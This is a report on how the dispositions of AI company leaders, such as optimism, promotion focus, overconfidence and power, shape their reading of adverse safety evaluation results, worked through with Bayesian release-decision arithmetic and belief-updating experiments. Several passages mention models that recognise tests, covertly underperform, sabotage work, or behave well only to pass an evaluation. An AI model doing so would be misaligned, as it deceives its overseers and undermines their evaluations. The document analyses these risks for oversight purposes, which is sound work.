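# How leaders' dispositions shape their reading of adverse AI evaluation results

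## What a bad evaluation result is, who reads it and which dispositions matter

Before a large AI developer releases a new model (the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot), its staff and outside specialists run tests called evaluations. Some check whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and others check how the model itself behaves. The results go to a few senior people at the company, who decide whether to release the model, hold it back or release it with restrictions.

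An adverse evaluation result is a finding from a test, run before or during release, that counts against releasing the model as it stands. Such findings are often ambiguous, so leaders have to interpret them. Psychologists have studied for decades how people take in unwelcome news, and management researchers have asked whether chief executives who focus on gains, or who are optimistic, run their companies differently. These dispositions might also affect how an AI company's leaders interpret an adverse result, and therefore what the company releases. No study appears to have measured both AI leaders' dispositions and their interpretation of test results, so the evidence has to come from neighbouring fields and the public record of releases.

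### The main kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | What people do | What counts as adverse |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | Staff set the model tasks that stand in for a harmful skill, such as hacking exercises or questions about laboratory work | The model does well |
| Red-teaming | People or programs deliberately try to make the model do harm or fail | They succeed, especially if they succeed easily |
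| Test of the model's own conduct, or alignment assessment | Staff put the model where it could deceive, sabotage or overstep its instructions | It does one of these things |
| Expert hands-on check | Specialists or experienced staff use the model freely and give an opinion | They think something is wrong, whatever the scores |
| User trial | Volunteers or a small share of customers use the model, and staff compare them with people who do not | Volunteers get better at something dangerous, or customers fare worse |

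Unlike on most tests, a high score on a dangerous-capability test is a bad result. A high score in biology may delight the engineers who trained the model and worry the colleagues who have to prevent its misuse, and the chief executive is responsible for both groups.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company combines several of these kinds of evidence. Staff run tests that can be repeated at scale, with thresholds fixed in advance to flag that a model may have gained a dangerous ability. They also weigh slower, more expensive evidence from expert red-teaming, consultations and evaluations by outside organisations. Reaching a threshold may prompt discussion, but a person decides the verdict through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

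Red-teaming in particular rarely produces a clear pass or fail. In material for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme for AI developers to describe their safety practices, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on its GPT-4o model before launch. Together they spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries, and they had access to successive versions for several months. An exercise of that size will probably turn up failures in almost any model. Somebody then has to judge how easily ordinary users could reproduce them, how bad the consequences would be and whether a fix has worked.

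Adverse results can also come well before anyone considers a launch date. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) places alignment testing and close monitoring at internal deployment, when the company's own staff start to use a model.

### Why results leave room for interpretation

Developers mostly define their danger thresholds in words. OpenAI's governance framework does quantify harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. But it defines the levels of ability that would create such a risk less precisely. A model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, and how much help is meaningful is a matter of opinion.

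Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, admits to the same difficulty in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks. A model crosses one of the policy's thresholds if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that one actor's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

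The policy comes closest to a numerical threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will treat that threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI capabilities start to advance at twice the earlier rate and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the change. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. That rate is fairly exact, but two careful people could look at the same curve and disagree about whether automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the change.

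A second difficulty is the verdict "cannot rule out". OpenAI explains in its governance framework that a low score on some tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score does not establish that the model has reached it. After a high score, the company often knows only that it can no longer rule this out. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated such a model as having reached the threshold, as a precaution and without direct evidence. A less cautious reader could take the same lack of direct evidence as permission to go ahead.

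In February, for example, Anthropic (2026) judged on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. In the same statement, it said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage work. Even readers with no stake in a finding can describe it in different strengths. After OpenAI disclosed its worries about the hacking skills of Astra, then an unreleased model, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described the model as possibly reaching a critical threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that Astra had "neared" it.

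Tests may also understate what a model can do. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance out of it, for example by giving it the right tools, several attempts or space to reason. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists full elicitation among the things that developers' policies have in common. But in October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. This is the sounder default, though it leaves open how much more the model can do.

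The last complication is that a model may recognise a test. OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control already includes models that can tell, if prompted, that they are under evaluation and may covertly underperform when instructed to. Anthropic writes of a technology that may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing". If a model behaves well because it has spotted the test, a clean result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. When the result is bad, a hopeful reader can use the same possibility to discount it, since bad behaviour in an obviously staged scene might be a kind of role-play. Either argument can be right in a given case, but a reader can choose the one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

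In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps and possible improvements in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is sensible to check because an alignment assessment can reassure readers only about the situations it covers.

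### The complaint about published reports

In 2025, an outside critique of evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made it clearer how much interpretation goes into them. It concluded that the reports mostly do not support the companies' claims of safety. Its main complaint was that the companies gave scores, often high ones, and then declared the model safe enough without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion or what score would have changed their minds.

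OpenAI's report on its o3 model shows the problem. The company listed four tests on biological threats. The model did well on one, which OpenAI said was close to saturation (models score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them), and matched or clearly beat human experts on the others. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. That may be right, but the scores are about as consistent with models that can already give that help. On hacking, OpenAI argued that its models did not solve professional-level challenges often enough to be dangerous, but one of its systems had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what success rate would be dangerous.

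The other two companies did little better. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for the biological and related risks of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human score for comparison. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4 below its level of concern and repeatedly noted that it was weaker than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might have dangerous abilities, and a weaker model can still be dangerous.

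The critique also quantified the elicitation problem. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skill, and later about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. Meta's testers got very poor results on one set of hacking tests, and other researchers with better methods raised the success rate from 5% to 100%. Such gaps matter for any argument about leaders' psychology, because even an impartial chief executive who believed the first figure would have been badly misinformed.

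The complaint concerns only what the companies published, and leaders may have seen fuller reasoning in private. A conclusion can also be right even if the company does not explain it. The critic accepted that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, although Meta's tests could not have shown this, and found Google DeepMind's hacking scores low enough to suggest safety. The critique does establish that an outsider could not reconstruct the companies' judgement, and so could not tell a reasonable reading of the evidence from a convenient one.

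The companies have since promised more of the missing reasoning. Anthropic now commits to Risk Reports that explain its overall assessment and whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured, evidence-based safety arguments before any large training run of a certain type continues. The company described this as an aspiration and conceded that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. That seems right, so the room for interpretation will shrink slowly.

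### Who decides on a release

At OpenAI, the evidence goes first to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. When OpenAI updated its rules, it said that the group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI (2025) says this committee can also delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

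The committee's members are not supposed to consider money. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points to a concession obtained by state attorneys general that allows the company's directors to consider only its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone when they deal with safety and security questions. That duty falls on directors, but executives usually decide whether to accept the advice.

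Some of this is changing. The Free Press Journal reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. The same month, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reported that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups, though this source is a machine-written summary of press coverage and deserves some caution. The advisory group's chair also changes, since its leadership rotates on one-year terms, according to an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

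Anthropic's procedure specifies more clearly who acts and in what order. Its own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weak methods and gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or deploy. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can choose some of the directors, only after making that decision. Risk Reports appear every three to six months rather than with every launch, but Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The officer also approves individual release decisions.

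Arguments about competitors are an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the company may also reason that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Deciding whether the role is major takes judgement, and the policy leaves judgement calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

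At both companies, then, a handful of executives normally make the final decision on an adverse result, and directors can oversee them. If dispositions matter at all, these people's dispositions would matter most.

### The dispositions and how researchers measure them

A disposition is a lasting tendency rather than a passing mood. Approach motivation is the disposition to be moved more by possible rewards than by possible harms. Dispositional optimism is a general expectation that the future will turn out well. A person can have either without the other, since someone may pursue rewards while expecting to miss most of them, and an optimist may have little desire for rewards.

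Psychologists usually measure both with questionnaires, but chief executives are notoriously reluctant to fill in surveys, as Cambridge Judge Business School's *‘My way’?* (2022) notes. Most research on them therefore infers character from what they write, what journalists write about them or what they do with their own money.

Promotion focus is an orientation toward achieving gains, and prevention focus is an orientation toward avoiding mistakes and losses. *Motivated to Acquire?* (Gamache, McNamara and colleagues, 2015), a study of company takeovers, explains that someone with a strong promotion focus most wants to avoid missing a good opportunity, while someone with a strong prevention focus most wants to avoid taking a bad one. In a release decision, the first error would be shelving a safe model and the second would be launching an unsafe one.

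The two orientations are almost unrelated. Gamache and colleagues cite a pooled correlation of 0.11, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A leader can be both eager for growth and very careful about mistakes, so ambition alone is not evidence of carelessness. Both orientations also shift with circumstances more than personality traits do, though less than moods do.

Gamache and colleagues measured chief executives' promotion and prevention focus by counting words in their annual letters to shareholders. They listed 27 promotion words, such as "gain" and "growth", and 25 prevention words, such as "loss" and "stability". Twenty-five scholars sorted the list and agreed unanimously on 39 of the 52 words. The researchers then compared word counts with questionnaire scores for 174 students, who wrote about their own studies. The correlation was 0.38 for promotion and 0.41 for prevention,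 so the two methods shared roughly 15% of their variation. That is respectable for this kind of measure but much too weak to judge one individual. Other people may also help write or edit a shareholder letter before the chief executive signs it.

Overconfidence covers three different mistakes, and researchers do not always specify which one they mean. Schumacher, Keck and Tang (2020), in *Biased interpretation of performance feedback*, distinguish between overestimating one's own ability, overestimating one's rank among others and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. Their study of American manufacturers concerns the first. All three could matter for an AI release. A leader might overestimate the company's ability to fix a fault after launch, overrate its safety work relative to that of rivals or feel too sure of a first impression of the model.

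Schumacher and colleagues used two measures of overconfidence. The first is based on stock options, which let an executive buy company shares at a fixed price. An executive who holds on to options that could be cashed in at a large profit is presumably betting that the shares will rise further. The researchers therefore classified chief executives as overconfident if, at least once in their first three years in office, they held on to options worth at least 67% more than their exercise price. For the second measure, they counted press articles that used words like "confident" or "optimistic" within ten words of the chief executive's name, subtracted the number with words like "cautious" or "frugal", and divided the result by the total.

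Both measures are clever, but neither fully isolates overconfidence. The press measure counts "optimistic" as a sign of overconfidence, so it cannot distinguish overconfidence from dispositional optimism. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that, in their model, a chief executive who overrates her own ability would behave like one who is simply hopeful about the economy, and they do not claim to separate the two fully. Findings about "overconfident" chief executives may therefore partly reflect optimism.

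Hubris is close to overconfidence, and researchers often measure both using executives' stock options and press articles. Hubris implies extreme confidence, often fed by praise, and suggests that a fall will follow. Narcissism is broader, involving a strong need for admiration and often an inflated view of one's ability. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires, while researchers who study executives tend to rely on indirect signs such as the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report. A narcissistic leader might resist an adverse result because it is embarrassing, even if they don't expect things to go well.

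Ordinary confidence belongs to none of these categories. The study behind the Cambridge Judge Business School article rated 106 chief executives, using about 7,000 words of speeches, interviews and letters for each. It distinguishes leaders with a positive but realistic view of themselves, who adjust to what they hear, from leaders with an inflated one. Its lead author, Christian Resick, regards ignoring feedback as the sign that confidence has become overconfidence. That is reasonable practical advice for a board, but it would be circular as an explanation of how leaders treat adverse results, because anyone who ignored a warning would count as overconfident for that reason alone. A useful measure of overconfidence has to be based on something other than the decision it is supposed to explain.

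Incentives are separate from disposition. Pay, a coming share sale or a rival's launch date can push even a naturally cautious leader toward release. Gamache and colleagues treat stock options as part of the situation and ask whether they strengthen or weaken the effect of a chief executive's orientation. Schumacher and colleagues treat the decision to keep options as a sign of character. Both uses make sense, but together they make a large holding of unexercised options hard to interpret, because a chief executive who has one may believe too much in the company and certainly has more to gain if its shares rise.

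## Three ways a disposition can turn a bad result into a release

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked why anyone would release an AI system that would seek power in ways its makers did not intend. He argued that the decision depends on what the decision-makers believe about the system and which costs and benefits they care about. Their beliefs depend on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tools are and how well they reason. The benefits that might tempt them include profit, prestige, the thrill of discovery, and the chance to cure diseases or keep up with a competitor.

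A leader's estimate of danger after a test also depends on their estimate before it. A disposition could therefore lead to a release in three ways: the leader might start with a lower estimate, raise it less after a bad result, or be more willing to release at a given level of danger.

### The arithmetic of a release decision

Suppose a leader thinks, before a test, that there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, meaning that it would cause serious harm if the company released it. The odds of danger are then 1:9. Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability when evidence arrives, gives the new odds:

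odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the model is unsafe than if it is safe. If a test flags 80% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4. It raises the odds that the model is unsafe from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31.

Whether 0.31 is too high depends on the stakes. Let G be the gain from releasing a safe model and L the loss from releasing an unsafe one, and let holding the model back be worth zero. If the probability of danger is p, a release is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. That is more than zero as long as

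p < G/(G + L)

The right-hand side is the release cutoff. If the loss from an unsafe release would be four times the gain from a safe one, L = 4G and the cutoff is 0.20. If the loss would be 99 times the gain, the cutoff is 0.01.

Holding a model back is rarely worth exactly zero. With L = 4G, a delay that costs the company half of G, perhaps because customers go to a rival, raises the cutoff from 0.20 to 0.30. A delay that is worth half of G, because staff can use it to repair the model, lowers the cutoff to 0.10. Few chief executives will do these calculations before a launch, and Carlsmith says his scheme doesn't require decision-makers to reason this way, but the formulas show exactly how two leaders with the same test report can disagree.

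### One bad result and four leaders

Imagine that four leaders receive the same adverse result, with a likelihood ratio of 4.

| Leader | Estimate before | Ratio the leader applies | Estimate after | Cutoff | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.10 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.20 | Hold |
| Hopeful from the start | 0.04 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.20 | Release |
| Discounts the result | 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | Release |
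| Accepts more risk | 0.10 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.33 | Release |

The discounting leader gives the result half its proper weight, which reduces its likelihood ratio from 4 to 4 to the power 0.5, or 2. The ratio falls to its square root because likelihood ratios multiply, so two independent results with a ratio of 2 are together as strong as one with a ratio of 4. The leader who accepts more risk reads the evidence as the careful leader does, but thinks an unsafe release would do only twice as much harm as a safe one would do good, so L = 2G and the cutoff is 0.33.

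The three releases look alike from outside. Each company received the same warning, launched anyway, and could truthfully announce that its leader judged the remaining risk acceptable. But a board that wanted to prevent another such launch would need to respond differently to each leader. It might need to show the hopeful leader how often similar models have caused trouble, and the discounting leader how reliable the test is. With the risk-accepting leader, it would have to argue about the stakes.

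The three can be told apart only if leaders' beliefs are recorded both before and after the result. An estimate recorded only afterwards would identify the leader who released at 0.31, but 0.14 and 0.18 are too close to show whether a leader started low or changed their estimate too little.

A leader can also decide to release because of small leanings on all three routes, none of which would look strange in a meeting. Someone who starts at a probability of 0.08 and treats the likelihood ratio as 3.2 will end at 0.22. If they also think the loss is 3.2 times the gain, their cutoff is 0.24, so they release.

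In this example, the leaders' differences change the decision only when the result is of middling strength. If the result had a likelihood ratio of 50, all four would hold the model, including the one who halves the weight of the evidence. If the ratio were 1.5, all four would release it. A finding that the company "cannot rule out" a danger may well be of middling strength.

### Telling asymmetric updating from general distrust

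The discounting leader in the table may distrust all tests or discount only unwelcome results. The second habit is called asymmetric updating. Researchers can't detect it from a person's response to a single bad result, so they have to compare responses to good and bad results of equal strength.

On the test described above, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 20/80, or 1/4, so it is as strong as a flag but in the opposite direction. After a clean result, a leader who distrusts all tests would move from 0.10 to about 0.05, while one who discounts only bad news would give the result its full weight and move to about 0.03. The difference grows with repetition: after three flags and three clean results, a leader who treats both kinds alike is back at 0.10, while one who discounts only bad news is down to about 0.01.

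A leader who follows Bayes' rule raises their estimate by 21 percentage points after the flag and lowers it by only 7 after the clean result. Comparing these changes in percentage points would make the leader look biased toward bad news, so the fair comparison is between the changes in the odds.

Good and bad results also often differ in strength as evidence, for instance when an unsafe model behaves well to pass, a possibility that Carlsmith raises too. Suppose that a test flags only 40% of unsafe models for this reason, and 10% of safe ones. A flag still has a likelihood ratio of 4 and should raise the estimated probability that a model is unsafe from 0.10 to 0.31, but a clean result should lower it only to 0.07. A leader who gave good and bad results equal weight would already be too optimistic.

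### What theory predicts for each disposition

Dispositional optimism fits the lower starting estimate most naturally, because an optimist will probably expect the new model to be safe. An optimist will not necessarily misread a test, however, and the hopeful leader in the table responds to the evidence perfectly.

The three kinds of overconfidence have different effects. A leader who overrates the company's safety work begins with a lower starting estimate. One who overrates its ability to fix faults after launch expects a smaller loss and so sets a higher cutoff. A leader who is too certain of their own beliefs may push a low starting estimate closer to zero and also mistake a contrary result for an error in the test.

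Promotion focus mainly affects the cutoff. In *Beyond Pleasure and Pain*, the original statement of regulatory focus theory, Higgins (1997) drew on signal detection, the study of how people decide whether a signal is present. He argued that people with a promotion focus tend to say yes because they are eager not to miss a signal, while people with a prevention focus tend to say no because they are wary of false alarms. In an experiment by Higgins and a colleague, some participants tried to earn a task they liked by doing well on a word-memory test, and others tried to avoid a task they disliked by not doing badly. The first group was more inclined to say that they recognised a word.

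The theory predicts that the same eagerness will make a leader readier to launch when the evidence is unclear, but only if the leader sees launching a safe model as the success. A red-teamer succeeds by finding a flaw, so a strong promotion focus might make a red-teamer raise more alarms.

Higgins also held that a prevention focus makes people more sensitive to bad outcomes. An adverse result suggests a possible loss, so a leader with a strong promotion focus and a weak prevention focus might give it too little weight. This prediction is more speculative than the one about the cutoff.

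The cutoff formula may not apply to a leader with a strong prevention focus. Higgins argued that once a prevention goal becomes a necessity, like the safety of one's child, people pursue it whether or not success is likely. He reported that when students considered taking a course, increasing the value of the reward made students with a strong promotion focus give more weight to their odds of doing well, while those with a strong prevention focus gave the odds less weight. A leader who saw preventing a catastrophe as a necessity might refuse to accept any chance of one, however small, in exchange for revenue.

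However, a later encyclopedia entry, *Regulatory Focus Theory*, notes that risky and conservative tactics can each serve either a promotion or a prevention focus, depending on circumstances. A prevention-focused leader might rush out a model because they fear that a less careful rival will otherwise set the standard.

A higher cutoff does not have to come from disposition either. Carlsmith observes that a release can be rational for a company but bad for society if others bear much of the harm. If half of a loss of 4G would fall on outsiders, a leader who ignored that half for this reason would have a cutoff of 0.33, the same as the risk-accepting leader in the table.

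### Power and the perception of risk

A chief executive's power may also strengthen some of these tendencies. *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) proposed that power activates approach motivation because it brings rewards and freedom. Powerful people should pay more attention to rewards, feel better, process information more automatically and act with less restraint. People with little power should pay more attention to threats and think more deliberately. For a leader with a bad test report, the theory predicts a higher cutoff, because the gains from a launch stand out, and a weaker response, because the warning gets less attention and less careful thought.

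*Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006) reports five studies in which people who felt powerful judged risks more optimistically and behaved more riskily. Their optimism accounted for the effect of power on their behaviour. The effect weakened when powerful people felt responsible, which matters for AI companies because their leaders may feel a great deal of responsibility. A press release on Newswise extended the findings to chief executives and heads of state, but the participants were students, and students who briefly feel powerful are a poor substitute for people who have run a company for years.

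Later evidence is less clear about the role of risk perception. Sekścińska, Rudzinska-Wojciechowska and Jaworska (2022), in *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking*, made some of their 388 participants feel powerful before offering them investments and gambles. They were more optimistic, invested more and gambled more boldly than participants made to feel powerless, but both groups rated their choices as similarly risky. Power might therefore raise people's cutoff for acceptable risk without changing their estimate of the danger. But participants rated their own choices, so those who took bigger gambles and reported the same risk may have underrated it.

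Keltner and colleagues' theory has also changed. Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, reviewed the research since 2003 and concluded that power intensifies the pursuit of whatever goal is most important to a person at the time, which is often not a pleasure or a reward. In one piece of evidence, dominant monkeys had higher levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation, but subordinate monkeys took more cocaine when they had the chance. If Guinote is right, power might make one chief executive more determined to launch first and another more determined to launch safely, so power alone would not predict how either responds to a warning.

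Guinote cites research in which powerful people took less advice and were more confident in their own opinions. This supports the worry that a chief executive may discount an adverse result, which at an AI company often arrives as advice from a committee. She also finds that dominant, assertive people are more likely to gain power. An association between high office and boldness could therefore arise because power changes people, because bold people rise, or both.

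### Avoiding the result altogether

A leader can also avoid a bad result by never asking for it. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews evidence that people sometimes avoid useful, free information even when they have no strategic reason to stay ignorant. They do so because information can make them feel better or worse, whether or not it helps them make a decision. For example, according to Carnegie Mellon University's account of the review, people at high risk of a disease may skip a definitive screening test.

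Such avoidance measurably lowers the average value of a release decision. Without a test, the careful leader in the table would release the model at 0.10, for an average value of 0.5G. If the leader runs the test that flags 80% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones, and holds the model after a flag, the average rises to 0.64G. The test is therefore worth running unless doing so would itself reduce that average by more than 0.14G.

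Narrowing a test is harder to spot than skipping it, because the AI company can still say truthfully that it tested the model. Carnegie Mellon's account calls failing to obtain information the clearest form of avoidance but adds that people have many others. A company could shorten the red-teaming, leave out the best elicitation methods or test only the settings in which the model is likely to do well. If the narrower test flags 40% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a flag is as informative as before, but the chance of getting one falls from 26% to 13% and the test is worth only 0.07G.

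A leader who skips a test may have an honest reason other than avoiding the result, since tests cost money and delay launches. That reason is less convincing when the test is cheap and quick, or when skipping it is expensive. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Loewenstein reserved the term "active information avoidance" for cases in which the information is free and accurate.

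Optimists may also skip a test without fearing its result. The hopeful leader who starts at 0.04 would release the model even after a flag, so would see the test as a waste of money. A leader who avoids the test out of dread probably does not expect good news. Optimism and avoidance can therefore leave the same test unrun for nearly opposite reasons, and again only a record of what the leader believed beforehand would show which reason applied.

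### When an optimistic reading is correct

An optimistic reading is correct when the facts behind it are correct. If about 4 in 100 comparable models have proved unsafe, 0.04 is the right starting estimate and the careful leader in the table is too pessimistic. Releasing the model at 0.14 would be the right decision, provided the cutoff of 0.20 reflects the real stakes.

Leaders can also be right to give a bad result little weight. For example, knowing only that a large red-teaming exercise found some failures gives a likelihood ratio close to 1. If a test flags 80% of unsafe models but also 60% of safe ones, a flag should raise the estimated probability that a model is unsafe only from 0.10 to 0.13. A leader who gives such a result little weight is reading it properly, though it helps if they said beforehand that the test gives many false alarms. A high cutoff for blocking release can be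 just as reasonable if the possible harm is small and the company can quickly withdraw the model.

A single outcome cannot show whether the leader's reading was reasonable. An estimate of 0.14 means that about one such model in seven will be unsafe, so a sound decision will sometimes end badly. At an estimate of 0.31, more than two models in three are safe even after the bad result. A leader who ignores results like this will usually release a safe model, and may come to believe that the tests are too pessimistic.

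## Experiments on how people and managers take in bad news

The most direct test of these predictions would be to ask AI executives to estimate the danger before and after reading an adverse evaluation result. No published experiment appears to have done this with executives or other staff at AI companies.

The closest studies do not directly measure how people respond to bad evaluation results. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and examined how arguments about AI safety shifted their views, but a general argument differs from a test result, which gives new information about a particular model. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), researchers asked developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to recall a recent product discussion about risk and to diagram the causes and consequences of one risk their team had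 tried to reduce. Their answers show which risks developers remember and act on, but not whether a bad finding changed their minds as much as it should have.

Real companies put leaders in the situation that such an experiment would copy. Under Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), senior leaders review the evaluation of a model's safeguards "as part of a go/no-go decision". Most of the available experiments instead involve students judging their own lives or abilities. Others involve people who felt powerful, or managers judging products or space missions.

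### Estimating a risk, learning the true rate and estimating again

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, studied 19 people aged 19 to 27 while they lay in a brain scanner. The experiment had four steps:

1. The participant read a short description of an unpleasant event, such as car theft or Parkinson's disease, and estimated how likely it was to happen to them.
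2. The screen showed the average probability for someone living in similar circumstances.
3. After going through 40 events in this way, the participant estimated the same risks again. A second list of 40 events followed.
4. The researchers compared the two estimates, separating events for which the average was better than the participant's first estimate from events for which it was worse.

In the researchers' illustration, one person estimates their risk of cancer at 40%, learns that the average is 30% and lowers their estimate to 31%. Another starts at 10%, learns the same average and raises their estimate only to 14%. The first person moved nine-tenths of the way to the average after good news, while the second moved a fifth of the way after bad news.

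The real participants showed the same pattern less starkly. Fifteen of the 19 changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. The slope relating the size of the change to the size of the gap was 0.72 for good news and 0.33 for bad news, and it was steeper for good news in every participant.

Sharot and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Participants remembered good and bad figures equally well, so they had not just forgotten the unwelcome ones. In half the trials, they estimated the chance that an event would not happen, so a dislike of high numbers could not explain the result either.

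However, participants had little at stake in these judgements, because the researchers paid them for taking part and did not penalise careless estimates. The average is also only a rough guide to any one person's risk. Someone with no family history of a disease has good reason to estimate their risk as below average, much as a leader may have good reason to think that a test designed for other models is weak evidence about theirs.

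### Paying people for accurate beliefs

Economists have tried to remove this ambiguity by fixing the strength of the news. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011) gave 656 undergraduates an IQ test and asked each how likely they were to have scored in the top half. Each student then received four messages, each placing them in the top or bottom half, and gave a new estimate after every message. Each message had a 75% chance of being correct, so it had a likelihood ratio of 3 for or against a top-half score.

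The researchers also gave students an incentive to answer honestly. They asked each student what percentage chance of winning a prize would be as attractive as getting the prize only if they had scored in the top half. A student who thought they had a 60% chance of being in the top half did best by answering 60%.

On average, the students changed their estimates by only 35% as much as Bayes' rule required. A student who began at 50% should have gone up to 75% after a good message, but with 35% of the proper change would have reached only about 59%. Psychologists call this general under-reaction conservatism. The students also changed their estimates about 15% more after good messages than after bad ones. Two good and two bad messages should have cancelled out, but students who received them ended up significantly more confident than they had started.

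If AI leaders behaved like these students, conservatism would matter much more than asymmetry for a single result. The careful leader in the earlier example starts with a 0.10 probability that the model is unsafe and should reach 0.31 after a flag with a likelihood ratio of 4. If that leader gives the flag 35% of its proper weight (raising the ratio to the power 0.35), they reach only 0.153, which is below their cutoff of 0.20, so they release the model. Adding an asymmetry of the size found among the students would lower the estimate only slightly more, to about 0.149.

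Being as slow to change their mind as an ordinary student is therefore enough for a leader to release a model that they should hold, even if they don't favour good news. Favouring good news would matter more over a long series of tests, where its effects accumulate. In practice, some of a leader's caution about trusting a test may be justified, since nobody tells them exactly how often the test is right.

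Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, tested how people revise their beliefs about their own intelligence and beauty, and paid them according to the accuracy of those beliefs. After good news, participants stayed fairly close to Bayes' rule. After bad news, they paid little attention to how strong the evidence was, and their new estimates were much harder to predict. A leader who reacted like this might treat a decisive failure much like a marginal one, rather than give every bad result slightly too little weight.

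In both experiments, some people also preferred not to know. Eil and Rao's participants were averse to more information after bad news. About 10% of the students in the IQ experiment would pay to avoid learning for certain which half they were in, and less confident students were more likely to do so. This fits the idea that people avoid tests out of dread rather than optimism.

### How the method can create the bias

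Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that the evidence from studies of life events is unreliable because the method can make unbiased people look optimistic. One reason is that people can hold separate beliefs about the average person's risk and their own. When an unbiased person learns the true average, the odds they give themselves should change by the same factor as the odds they give the average person.

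Suppose someone has good reason to think their odds of suffering an event are half the average person's. The table shows how this person should respond to good and bad news if the true average is 30%.

| News | Average they expected | Own risk before | Own risk after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 33% | 18% | 16 points down |
| Bad | 10% | 5% | 18% | 12 points up |

In both cases, the person was wrong about the average by 20 points and then followed Bayes' rule exactly, but their estimate changed more after good news. The usual analysis exaggerates this difference because it compares the change with the gap between the person's own first estimate and the true average. That gap is 3 points in the good-news case and 25 in the bad-news case, so the change appears to be almost five times the gap after good news and half of it after bad news.

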